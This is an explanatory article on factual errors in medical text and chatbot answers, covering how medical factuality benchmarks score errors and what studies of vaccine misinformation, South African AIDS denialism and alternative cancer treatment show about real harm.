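# Factual errors in medical text: the harm they do and why medicine needs its own factuality tests

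## What a factual error in medical text is, and the case for testing it separately

Medical text is any writing that informs people about health or illness, such as a hospital leaflet, an encyclopedia entry, a forum post or a chatbot's reply. Readers use it to decide whether a symptom matters, whether to take a drug and whether to see a doctor, so a mistake can harm someone. Some researchers who test the factual accuracy of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have concluded that medicine needs its own accuracy tests. Their case depends on how much harm false health information does and whether an ordinary accuracy test would catch the errors that cause it.

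### One medical answer and the terms that apply to it

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a blood test before breakfast showed a glucose level of 7.5 mmol/L (millimoles per liter, the unit most countries use for blood sugar) and asks what to do. A sound answer might run:

> A fasting glucose of 7.5 is high. The normal range is 3.9 to 6.1, and 7.0 or more on two tests means diabetes, so a second test is needed. Eating less sugar and walking briskly for half an hour a day help lower it. If they are not enough, metformin is a common first drug. Being very thirsty, passing a lot of urine or having blurred vision as well is a reason to see a doctor without delay.

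*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can spot errors in Chinese medical writing. Its sample material includes a longer text on the same blood result.

A claim is a single statement from a longer text that can be checked on its own. "The normal range is 3.9 to 6.1" and "metformin is a common first drug" are both claims. The answer above contains six or seven claims, depending on whether the advice about sugar and walking counts as one or two.

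Checking a claim requires a reference source, which is the document or set of documents the claim is compared against. The choice of source can determine whether the claim counts as an error. For example, the World Health Organization classifies fasting glucose as impaired from 6.1 mmol/L, while the American Diabetes Association uses a threshold of 5.6. A chatbot that calls a reading of 5.8 normal is therefore correct by the first threshold and wrong by the second.

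A factual error is a statement that the best available evidence contradicts, or that is false for the patient it addresses. Misinformation is a broader term for false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person or system that spreads it. For example, a relative might post in good faith that 7.5 is a normal reading. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive, as when a supplement seller posts the same sentence, knowing it is false, to keep customers away from doctors. A patient who believes either post is equally badly off, so a test of factual accuracy measures whether a statement is true, regardless of motive.

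Researchers use the word "misinformation" more loosely than this. *Defining Health Misinformation* (Pope, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 60 papers from nine disciplines and found disagreement about which content counts and about who should decide when the evidence is uncertain. It reports that as many as 85% of papers give no explicit definition. The explicit definitions tend to rest on falsehood and on conflict with the best evidence or expert advice. Two studies that each count "misinformation" may well be counting different things, so anyone combining their results should first check how each one uses the word.

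A hallucination is a convincing but false statement that a language model produces. For example, a chatbot might support its advice with a clinical trial that never took place. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models for medical reasoning, still lists hallucination among the open challenges. Human authors make factual errors too, and most of the definitions here apply to leaflets as well as chatbots.

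A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or texts, with a scoring rule, that measures how often a system is factually right. For example, we could write a hundred variants of the glucose answer, add an error to half of them, and give a model one point for each variant it correctly labels as accurate or inaccurate.

### Four ways for the answer to be wrong

The simplest failure is a false statement. If a text gives the upper end of a laboratory test's normal range as 8.1 instead of 6.1, a reader with a result of 7.5 will conclude that nothing is wrong. He et al. class wrong reference ranges as conceptual errors, along with wrong doses and wrong explanations of how a disease works. Anyone with a current guideline can catch such an error without knowing who asked the question.

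A true statement can become a factual error when it is given to the wrong patient. Metformin is a common first drug for high blood glucose, but the kidneys clear it from the body. In people with severe kidney disease it can build up and, rarely, make the blood dangerously acidic, so doctors do not start them on it. Telling such a person that metformin is the next step is a factual error, even though the same sentence would be true for another patient. If the user mentioned the kidney disease, the answer is clearly wrong. If not, it is harder to say whether the answer was wrong or merely lacked a question about kidney disease. A checker who sees the answer without the user's question cannot tell at all. None of the eight error types that He and colleagues define explicitly covers this case.

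Statements can also go out of date. Until 1997, doctors in the United States diagnosed diabetes at a fasting glucose of 7.8 mmol/L or above. That year an expert committee of the American Diabetes Association lowered the threshold to 7.0. An answer that describes 7.5 as "raised, but short of diabetes" was therefore correct in 1996 but is wrong now. Old textbooks and web pages still give the old threshold, and language models are trained on old pages too. Benchmarks also go out of date, so a model graded against a 1996 answer key would lose marks for giving today's correct answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the medical knowledge in their own benchmark may become outdated.

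The fourth failure is a missing warning. If the answer's last sentence, about thirst, urine and blurred vision, is left out, every remaining claim is still true, but a reader whose diabetes is already getting out of control may stay home and go for a walk. This is an error of omission, which means leaving out something the reader needed to avoid harm. An error of commission is recommending or stating something harmful or false. An omission is not a statement, so it falls outside the definition of a factual error, but it can do the same damage. It is also hard to test for, because someone who checks the text claim by claim will find no false claims.

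The original sample text shows how easily this happens. It describes 7.5 as elevated and adds that thirst and blurred vision may be signs of diabetes. It does not mention that 7.5 is above the diagnostic threshold and would mean diabetes if a second test confirmed it. The feedback that accompanies the sample praises its medical knowledge as accurate and its advice as complete. That feedback comes from an early stage, when He and colleagues were screening texts for quality and had not yet judged their truth. The praise is fair if each sentence is read on its own, but readers need to know what a good answer would contain to notice what is missing.

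### Scoring a checker: precision, recall and F1

Most results in this field are scores for a checker, either a person or a model, that reviews a set of items and flags the ones it judges to be wrong. For example, a checker might be given ten claims about blood glucose, four of which are false. It flags five claims, and three of those five are false.

Precision is the share of flagged items that the checker rightly flagged: 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag: 3 out of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number:

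F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Other checkers, given the same ten claims, would score as follows.

| Checker | Claims flagged | Of these, false | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A cautious one | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One that flags everything | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

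The checkers in the top two rows have the same F1, but clinicians would not treat them as equally good. The cautious checker raises no false alarms but misses two false claims, while the other misses one and wrongly flags two true claims. Which is better depends on what the claims are about, which F1 does not take into account. Missing an error in a drug dose is worse than prompting an unnecessary second check, but false alarms about sound advice could put people off a treatment they need.

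The bottom row shows that a checker with no medical knowledge can score an F1 of 0.57 by flagging every claim. That score rises with the share of false claims in the set. If half the claims were false, flagging everything would give a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 that the other two checkers got on the original ten claims. An F1 in the high 0.60s can therefore reflect real skill or none, and readers need to know the mix of true and false claims to interpret it.

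### The argument for a separate test

The case that He and colleagues made in September 2025, in the first version of their paper, has two premises and a conclusion.

1. False health information does serious harm to public health.
2. General tests of factual accuracy miss the knowledge needed to judge medical claims.
3. Therefore medical text needs factuality tests of its own.

They argue that general benchmarks miss the "domain-specific nuances" that medicine calls for, and that false medical information can seriously harm public health. Their examples of general benchmarks are HaluEval, a large collection of examples for detecting hallucinations, and SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have one right answer. They also say that existing medical benchmarks cover too few kinds of text, and offer their own to address this.

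Medicine needs its own factuality tests only if false health information does serious harm and general tests fail to identify the systems that get medicine wrong. If the harm were small, the gap in testing would matter little, and if general tests already identified those systems, a separate test would waste physicians' time however great the harm.

The second premise is also ambiguous. It may mean that general benchmarks contain little medicine, which anyone can check by reading the questions, or that a system's score on a general benchmark poorly predicts how often it makes medical errors. Only the second reading supports the conclusion, and it does not follow from the first. A test with no medical questions could still rank systems correctly if whatever reduces a model's errors about history also reduces its errors about drugs. He and colleagues assert the premise without testing it. Their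 closest evidence is that most of one model's mistakes came from a lack of medical knowledge, which shows that such knowledge matters but not that a general score would fail to reflect it.

They do cite a source for the public-health premise, the same one both times they mention the harm. It is Wang and Togher's *Health Misinformation on Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a two-page article published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2024. The journal labels it a Viewpoint, and its one-line abstract describes a discussion of strategies for dealing with misinformation. Wang and Togher's own university, Boston University, calls it a commentary in *Social Media Has Potential to ‘Enhance Rather Than Undermine Mental Well-Being’*. Wang and Togher recommend that schools teach pupils to use fact-checking tools, that parents talk with their children without judging them, and that health experts press for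 policies against misleading content. They also warn of harm, chiefly from unsafe dieting advice and retouched photographs that can push young people toward disordered eating.

This is sensible advice, but it is not a measurement. It concerns adolescents and posts on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram, whereas the premise concerns the public, and He and colleagues want to make language models safe for medical use. A retouched photograph also isn't a claim that can be checked. The premise may still be true, but it needs evidence that the cited source doesn't provide.

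### How many people ask chatbots about their health

About a third of US adults (34%) now use chatbots for health, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of all adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use is most common among adults under 30, at 44%, compared with 17% of those 65 and over.

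Regular use is somewhat lower but has grown fast. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found in June that 29% of adults use chatbots for health information at least monthly, nearly as many as the 31% who use social media. The chatbot figure was 17% in 2024, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026).

The company figures are larger because they cover the world. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare in January, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, did so each week. "Healthcare" here includes questions about navigating the health system as well as questions about illness. A newer company estimate, for October 2026, counts messages instead of people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers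 in five US cities* gives it as more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare in the United States alone, so many of the people affected by an answer never see the conversation.

In the Pew survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% found it of little or no help. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because someone wrongly told that 7.5 is a normal reading will probably still find the answer very helpful. A doctor may later correct the error, but many users don't go on to consult one. In a March poll, KFF (2026) found that 58% of those who had asked an AI system about their physical health then consulted a doctor or other provider.

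The harm done by wrong medical answers depends on more than the number of people who ask. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of the 40 million people who ask each day received a seriously wrong answer. That would be 400,000 people a day. The number harmed would depend on how many believed the answer, how many of those acted on it, and how many of those were hurt as a result. If any of these shares were close to zero, the total harmed would be small.

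The first step is to estimate those shares, because they determine whether the first premise holds and which errors a test should focus on. The next is to find out whether a general benchmark already identifies the systems that make such errors. There is reason to design a medical test only if it does not. The designers would then have to decide which claims to check, which sources to check them against, who should judge them, and how much each kind of error should count.

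## Measuring whether false claims change health decisions

Most research on whether people act on false medical claims is about vaccination, because false claims about vaccines are common and health authorities record who gets vaccinated. Far less research examines whether false claims lead people to take the wrong drug or put off seeing a doctor.

### Three study designs

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see either a false claim or something else, then ask both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck must come from what they read. These experiments are unrealistic, however, because participants read a post because a survey company pays them to, and minutes later they report what they intend to do. Researchers rarely check what participants actually do afterward, and it would be unethical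 to show people falsehoods about a vaccine and then wait to see who goes unvaccinated.

A natural experiment uses an event the researchers did not arrange, such as a court ruling, that exposes some people to a claim more than others for reasons unrelated to their views. Researchers can then compare the groups' vaccination records, which show what people did. But they rarely know what anyone read, and they have to argue that nothing else affected the groups differently at the same time.

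The weakest design compares people or countries as they are. In *Psychosocial and Social Security Risks Linked to Vaccine Misinformation in Romania*, Mărcău, Peptan and colleagues (2026) asked 1,005 Romanian adults how far they agreed with 15 statements typical of fake news, and what they thought of vaccination. The two sets of answers were clearly related. False claims may put people off vaccines, but distrust of doctors could also lead people both to refuse vaccines and to believe the claims, or people could take up the claims afterwards to justify a refusal. The researchers also recruited volunteers online, so the participants do not represent Romania.

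Comparisons between countries have similar problems. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (APA) by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), cites a study of 166 countries between 2000 and 2018. In that study, each extra point on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a drop of 2 percentage points in vaccination. Following the same countries over time controls for whatever stays constant in each, but not for changes such as a government losing its citizens' trust, which could both invite disinformation and lower vaccination.

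### Showing false posts to people in the UK and the US

In September 2020, before either country had a COVID-19 vaccine, Loomba and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized experiment in the UK and the US. One group saw five social media posts containing misinformation about the vaccine, and the other saw factual information. Among people who had said they would "definitely" take a vaccine, the misinformation lowered intent by 6.2 percentage points in the UK (uncertainty interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 in the US (4.0 to 8.8), relative to the factual information. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these declines. Posts that sounded scientific were associated with larger declines.

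Six points is a large drop for five posts, but it does not mean that 6% of people would have gone without the vaccine. Someone who moved from "definitely" to a less certain yes counts toward the decline and may still get vaccinated. The comparison group read factual information, which may have raised their intent, so some of the gap could come from that information rather than the false posts. Participants also could not yet act on their answers. Van der Linden and colleagues describe the decline as small.

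### Italy after the Rimini ruling

In March 2012 a court in Rimini, Italy, ruled that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused a child's autism and awarded the family compensation. The vaccine does not cause autism. National newspapers covered the ruling, and the claim then spread online. Google searches in Italy for "vaccines autism" rose by 600% compared with the years before.

Carrieri, Madio and Principe (2019), in *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, used this ruling to study whether parents vaccinated their children. They reasoned that newspapers carried the story everywhere, but the online version reached more people in regions where more households could get broadband. Broadband coverage depended largely on old telephone lines and terrain, which have little to do with parents' opinions of vaccines. If online misinformation influenced parents, vaccination should have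 fallen further after the ruling in regions with better coverage.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that two regions both vaccinate 91% of children against MMR before the ruling, and that the second has broadband coverage 10 points higher. Afterwards the first falls to 89.0% and the second to 87.6%. The first region's drop of 2.0 points is what would have happened anyway, and the further 1.4 points in the second is the effect that the researchers attribute to the internet. Carrieri and colleagues did this for all 21 Italian regions and autonomous provinces from 2006 to 2016, with an equation that in simplified form is:

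vaccination rate = a × after + b × broadband + c × (after × broadband) + other factors

Here "after" is 1 once the court has ruled and 0 before, and c is the extra change after the ruling for each point of broadband coverage. For MMR, c was −0.144, so 10 more points of broadband coverage went with a further fall of 1.44 percentage points in vaccination. As a check, the study repeated the analysis 2,000 times with randomly chosen dates and broadband coverage levels. The effects estimated in these random runs averaged close to zero, and the real ones were more extreme than almost all of them.

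The fall in vaccination is a change in actual behavior, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey answer, but it is less clear that the autism claim caused it. Broadband coverage measures how many households could connect, and those that did connect found much else online besides the Rimini story. Vaccination against polio, hepatitis B, and diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough also fell, by 1.1 to 1.6 points for every 10 points of broadband coverage, though the ruling concerned only MMR. Fear of one vaccine may have spread to the others, or the internet may have spread a wider distrust of health authorities, of which the autism claim was only a part.

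A later Italian study found no such spread. In *Vax Populi*, Giaccherini, Kopinska and Rovigatti (2022) collected vaccine-related tweets in Italian from 2013 to 2018, used a language-processing program to classify their stance, and matched them with vaccination rates in each municipality. Skeptics tend to follow other skeptics, which would make a simple comparison confuse cause and effect, so they used the posts of "friends of friends", people whom a user's contacts follow but the user does not. A rise of 10 percentage points in anti-vaccine sentiment lowered the MMR vaccination rate by 0.43 points, from an average of 89.5%. Rates did not fall for vaccines that false stories had not targeted, including the six-in-one injection that protects against polio and hepatitis B.

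The two studies also differ on which vaccines were compulsory. Carrieri and colleagues treat MMR as compulsory during their period and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib) as only recommended, and suggest this as a reason they found no significant fall for Hib. According to Giaccherini and colleagues, MMR was only recommended until 2017, and children often got the Hib vaccine in the same injection as the compulsory ones. If they are right, the legal difference cannot explain the Hib result. A simpler explanation is that the Hib estimate, a fall of 0.73 points with a standard error of 0.54, is too imprecise to distinguish from the others.

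Both studies find that MMR vaccination fell where people had more contact with online skepticism. Their effect sizes are not comparable, because one is for a 10-point change in broadband and the other is for a 10-point change in sentiment. The Rimini case is also not typical of false claims, because a judge backed the claim.

### From single headlines to the whole of Facebook

Neither design measures the effect of false content across a whole population, which also depends on how many people see each post. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments with viewing records to estimate the total effect on the platform's roughly 233 million US users.

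The researchers began with two randomized experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Participants reported how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing the post, so the researchers could measure the change in each person. A single piece of misinformation lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. Some items lowered intentions much more than others, and falsehood alone did not make an item persuasive.

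The other experiment tested 90 widely shared articles about vaccines on 10,122 people. Separate raters judged whether each headline was surprising, plausible, familiar or favorable to a political party, and how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed or helped health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted how much a headline lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. False headlines lowered it more than true ones, but once the researchers accounted for suggested harm, falsity made no significant further difference. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or low-quality site made no significant difference either.

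Allen and colleagues could not test every article that circulated, so they used these results to predict the effects of the rest. They took 13,206 links about the COVID-19 vaccine that Facebook users had shared widely in the first three months of 2021 and predicted each headline's effect using human ratings and a language-processing model. They then combined each prediction with the number of users who had seen the link.

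These links received 2.7 billion views, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, went to links that fact-checkers had flagged as false, out of context or partly false. That is 0.037 views for each of the 233 million users, or about one view for every 27 people. At 1.5 points per view, this lowers the average user's intention by 0.056 points. *Study*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, gives the researchers' own figure as 0.05.

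Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points, 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did. CIDRAP reports that such stories had hundreds of millions of views. If each view lowered intentions by 1 point, somewhat less than a view of a flagged falsehood did, the average user would need to see 2.28 such stories to produce that drop, or about 530 million views across all users. The gap would then come from unflagged stories having about 60 times as many views, despite a weaker effect per view.

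In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that "a healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the headline had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all links flagged by fact-checkers combined. If each view lowered a user's intention to get vaccinated by 1 point, this headline alone would have lowered the average user's intention by 0.24 points, over four times the effect of all the flagged links.

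### From 2.3 percentage points to 3 million people

Allen and colleagues estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the skeptical stories. If a drop of 1 point means that one person in a hundred stops intending to get vaccinated, a drop of 2.28 points among 233 million users is about 5.3 million people. The estimate therefore implies that about 56% of them would otherwise have got vaccinated. The gap between the two figures allows for people who say they will get vaccinated and never do, and for those who say they won't and later change their minds.

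| | Flagged by fact-checkers | Unflagged, vaccine-skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in intention, average user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |
| Lost intentions among 233 million users | about 117,000 | about 5.3 million |
| Lost vaccinations, at 56% of lost intentions | about 65,000 | about 3 million |

In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls the 3 million a "back-of-the-envelope estimate", and it should be treated as one. If only a quarter of the lost intentions would have become vaccinations, the total falls to 1.3 million. The experiments measured intentions immediately after reading. If half the effect wears off before people book an appointment, the total falls further, to about 650,000.

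The estimate also depends on how the views were spread across users. Suppose a quarter of users accounted for all 530 million views, so that 58 million people saw about nine skeptical headlines each. If every headline lowered intentions by another percentage point, the total would stay at 5.3 million lost intentions. If only the first three had any effect, it would be about 1.7 million. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition increases belief in a claim, with the largest increases in the first few exposures, so later headlines seem likely to have had less effect than earlier ones.

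The data covered only links, and leaving out photos, text posts and videos uploaded directly to Facebook would make the estimate too low. VaccineNation calls the result a lower bound for this reason, but the other uncertainties could still bring the number down.

The comparison between flagged and unflagged content is much more reliable than the 3 million figure because it depends mainly on view counts, which Facebook recorded. Even if the predicted effect of unflagged stories were ten times too high, their total effect would still be more than four times that of flagged ones.

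Falsehoods may still be harmful. Facebook deliberately showed flagged links to fewer people, so the 0.05-point effect was measured while the platform was suppressing false content. Fact-checkers also read only a fraction of what circulates. Sites with a reputation for low credibility received 5.1% of the views, or about 138 million, and some of their unflagged stories were probably false.

### True stories that mislead

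The *Tribune* headline contains three claims: a healthy doctor died, he had received the vaccine two weeks before, and the CDC was investigating. A reader is likely to infer a fourth, that the vaccine killed him, for which there was no evidence at the time. A checker who compares each claim with the evidence would find no error, because the headline never states the fourth.

The reader didn't know how often such deaths happen by coincidence. If 10 million people with an ordinary annual risk of dying of 3 in 1,000 received a harmless vaccine, about 30,000 would still die over the following year, about 1,150 of them in the first two weeks after the injection. A newspaper could truthfully report a different one of these 1,150 deaths every day for three years.

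How much text a test includes also matters. MIT Sloan notes that the body of the *Tribune* article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline on Facebook probably never opened the article. A grader who reads the full article might reasonably pass it because of text that most of those people probably never saw.

Whether the findings of Allen and colleagues support the claim that health misinformation does serious harm depends on how misinformation is defined. They count only content that fact-checkers flagged, and by that definition the measured harm is small. Van der Linden and colleagues include any information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading", and give the *Tribune* headline as an example. By their definition, the harm could amount to millions of missed vaccinations. But a medical accuracy test justified by the larger figure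 would have to detect the *Tribune* headline, and checking facts one by one would miss it.

Two competent graders could agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether a statement is false. In November 2025, for example, the CDC changed its website to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". Read strictly, this is hard to fault, because no study can exclude an effect too small to detect. But KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) calls the statement false, because large studies have looked for a link and found none.

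In an experiment in *Science*, *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), researchers divided 2,989 US adults into three groups, who read the new CDC text, the old text stating that there is no link between vaccines and autism, or neither. People who read the new text saw vaccines as riskier than people who read the old text did, and it reduced their intention to get vaccinated, whatever their politics, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026). But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the phrase about ruling out a link. The new text also stated that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, and a fact-checker could investigate that accusation. The CDC revised the page again in 2026, but Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism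 Statement* that it still describes the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based.

Suggested harm predicted the effect of a headline, but penalizing any text that makes a vaccine sound dangerous would also penalize accurate warnings. In March 2021 Italy suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for four days. The news was true, and people were entitled to hear it. *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* (Deiana, 2022) compared use of the AstraZeneca vaccine with that of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had followed the same trend until the suspension. Over the next three weeks, AstraZeneca vaccinations ran 60% below their earlier trend.

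In a better test, graders would judge what a typical reader would conclude from the text and check that conclusion against the evidence. A reader of the *Tribune* headline would conclude that the vaccine can kill healthy people within weeks, and graders would assess how strong the evidence for that was. A reader of a leaflet that gives the actual frequency of a rare side effect would correctly conclude that the risk is small but real. The drawback is that graders must agree on what readers infer as well as on what is true. Allen and colleagues had raters make a similar judgment about headlines, and the ratings predicted how readers responded, so people can at least make useful judgments of this kind.

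### The dispute over how much behavior changes

Allen told MIT Sloan that little research shows that exposure to misinformation causes harm. The APA statement gives this view some support. In the studies that van der Linden and colleagues reviewed, misinformation typically had very large effects on people's beliefs, modest effects on their attitudes and small effects on their intentions. This is to be expected if a belief is only one influence on a decision. A parent may half-believe that a vaccine is risky and still accept it because the family doctor recommends it or the school requires it.

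Van der Linden and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which misinformation worsened people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions in 49% of studies. Few of the studies measured behavior directly. The share of studies that find an effect is a poor measure of its size. If false claims always had a small effect, and the typical study were large enough to detect it half the time, about half the studies would report an effect. If false claims had no effect, only about 1 study in 40 should find significant harm by chance, at the usual statistical threshold. So 49% is good evidence that some misinformation influences people, unless researchers have left a great many null results unpublished.

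Small studies can miss effects that matter across a large population. Béchard, Gramaccia and colleagues (2024), in *The Resilience of Attitude Toward Vaccination*, had 525 Canadians read one of four versions of an article about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines, two of them slanted to make the risks seem substantial. People's general attitude to vaccination mattered most in how they judged the information, and the researchers concluded that one such article may not be enough to change how hesitant someone is. That is plausible, but the sample was too small to detect a small effect. With about 260 people in each of two groups, and half of them answering yes to a question about getting vaccinated, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 9 points. A 1.5-point effect would be far too small to detect, but among 233 million people it would amount to 3.5 million.

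Another objection is that only a minority sees this material. Guess, Nyhan and colleagues analyzed the web browsing of representative samples of Americans between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that 84% visit a page about vaccines in a given year but only 18.5% visit a vaccine-skeptical one. Skeptical pages make up 7.5% of the vaccine pages people view, by their estimate. If the people who visit skeptical pages are mostly convinced already, the pages change few decisions.

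But browsing records miss many of the ways a claim spreads. By April 2025, 63% of US adults had heard the false claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, according to KFF, and many of them must have heard it from friends, television or social media. The *Tribune* headline reached more than a fifth of Facebook's US users, most of whom would never have looked for an anti-vaccine site. The evidence on whom exposure affects most is mixed. In the Italian Twitter data, it shifted users who favored vaccines more than those who opposed them, but Allen and colleagues found no significant difference by people's earlier intentions.

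The most serious objection, which nobody has fully answered, is the shortage of behavioral evidence. Loomba and colleagues and Allen and colleagues randomized what people saw but measured only intentions to vaccinate. Carrieri and colleagues and Giaccherini and colleagues had real vaccination records but could not separate the effect of one false claim from that of everything else people saw online. Deiana's study shows that news about risk can change behavior quickly and by a lot, but that news was true, came from the government and was hard to miss. Some of the people who avoided AstraZeneca may also have taken another vaccine instead. These studies make it likely that false and misleading claims prevent some vaccinations, but they do not settle whether the effect is a fraction of a percentage point or several points.

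It is also uncertain how far these results apply to other medical decisions. Most adults have an opinion about vaccines before they read anything, and they have usually heard the other side. Someone who asks what a glucose reading of 7.5 means may have no opinion and read only one answer. A false claim could well have a larger effect on that person than the 1.5 points that Allen and colleagues measured, but their experiments did not test this.

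## Counting the illness and deaths that follow

To show that a false claim caused illness or death, researchers need evidence that people encountered the claim, believed it, made a different decision because of it, and fell ill or died as a result. Few studies cover all of these steps. *A Comprehensive Analysis of COVID-19 Misinformation, Public Health Impacts, and Communication Strategies* (Kisa and Kisa, 2024) reviewed 21 studies, most of which measured attitudes, intentions or behavior rather than disease.

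An estimate also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the claim. Suppose 1,000 patients go without a drug that lowers their risk of dying from 10% to 4%, and 100 of them die. With the drug, 40 would still have died, so 60 died because they went without it. Now suppose that 600 of the patients believed a rumor that the drug was poisonous, but 400 of them could not have afforded it in any case. The rumor kept the other 200 from taking the drug and so caused 12 deaths (6% of 200), although a news report could also give the toll as 100 or 60.

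### Delayed HIV treatment in South Africa

In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa said that zidovudine, an antiretroviral drug used to suppress HIV, was toxic and that the government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. Trials had shown that zidovudine's benefits far outweigh its side effects, and almost all scientists had long accepted that HIV causes AIDS.

In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many deaths the delay caused. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who got treatment and the share who could have. In 2004, for example, just under 10% got treatment and 40% could have, so they attributed 30% of that year's 320,000 deaths, or 96,000, to the delay.

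| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated | Could have been treated | Deaths attributed to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

Treated patients can still die of AIDS, but later, so the estimate also gives the loss in years. With treatment, the 334,300 people would have lived an average of 6.7 years longer, a total loss of about 2.2 million years of life. A similar calculation for nevirapine, a drug that makes a mother less likely to pass HIV to her baby, adds about 35,000 infected babies and 1.6 million lost years of life.

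The fourth column is the weakest part, because nobody observed how many people South Africa could have treated. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that coverage could have reached 50% by the end of 2005. If it could have reached only 40%, the total falls to 226,800, and if it could have reached 70%, it rises to 503,300. Their assumption looks cautious, since neighboring Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%. The economist Nicoli Nattrass made an independent estimate by comparing South Africa as a whole with the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. If the whole country had matched that province, about 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007, according to the campaign site AIDSTruth. Her estimate covers a longer period, so the two totals agree less closely than they seem to, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

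Both figures count the deaths that followed from the government's decisions. Attributing those deaths to a false claim assumes that the government would have acted promptly without it, and there is some reason to doubt that. According to *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance*, Mbeki came across the denialist arguments in a newspaper article defending a health minister who was already resisting the drugs. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* suggests that an anti-colonial agenda may have mattered more to him than the promoters of alternative remedies did.

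Suppose the government would have delayed the program by two years anyway for other reasons, so that 5% of patients could have had treatment in 2002 and 30% in 2005. The same arithmetic still gives about 80,500 deaths, a quarter of the published figure. Cost alone doesn't explain the delay well either, because the government restricted nevirapine that the manufacturer had offered free and blocked a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

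### Alternative medicine in place of cancer treatment

Mbeki's decision affected a whole country, but individual cancer patients also turn down treatments such as surgery or chemotherapy. The National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death* describes a 2018 study in which Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale searched for such patients in the National Cancer Database, a US registry. Among 1.68 million people with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs, they found 281 who had at first refused all conventional treatment and used an alternative therapy instead. They matched each with two similar patients who had received conventional treatment and compared survival over about five years.

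The study's abstract, as reproduced on the doctors' website theMednet, gives a hazard ratio of 2.50 (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 3.27), so at any given time patients on alternative medicine were dying at two and a half times the rate of conventionally treated patients. The ratio was 5.68 for breast cancer, 4.57 for colorectal cancer and 2.17 for lung cancer. These ratios compare death rates at a given time, which differ from the total share of patients who die over several years. If 10% of conventionally treated patients die within five years, a death rate five times as high would kill about 41% in that time, rather than 50%.

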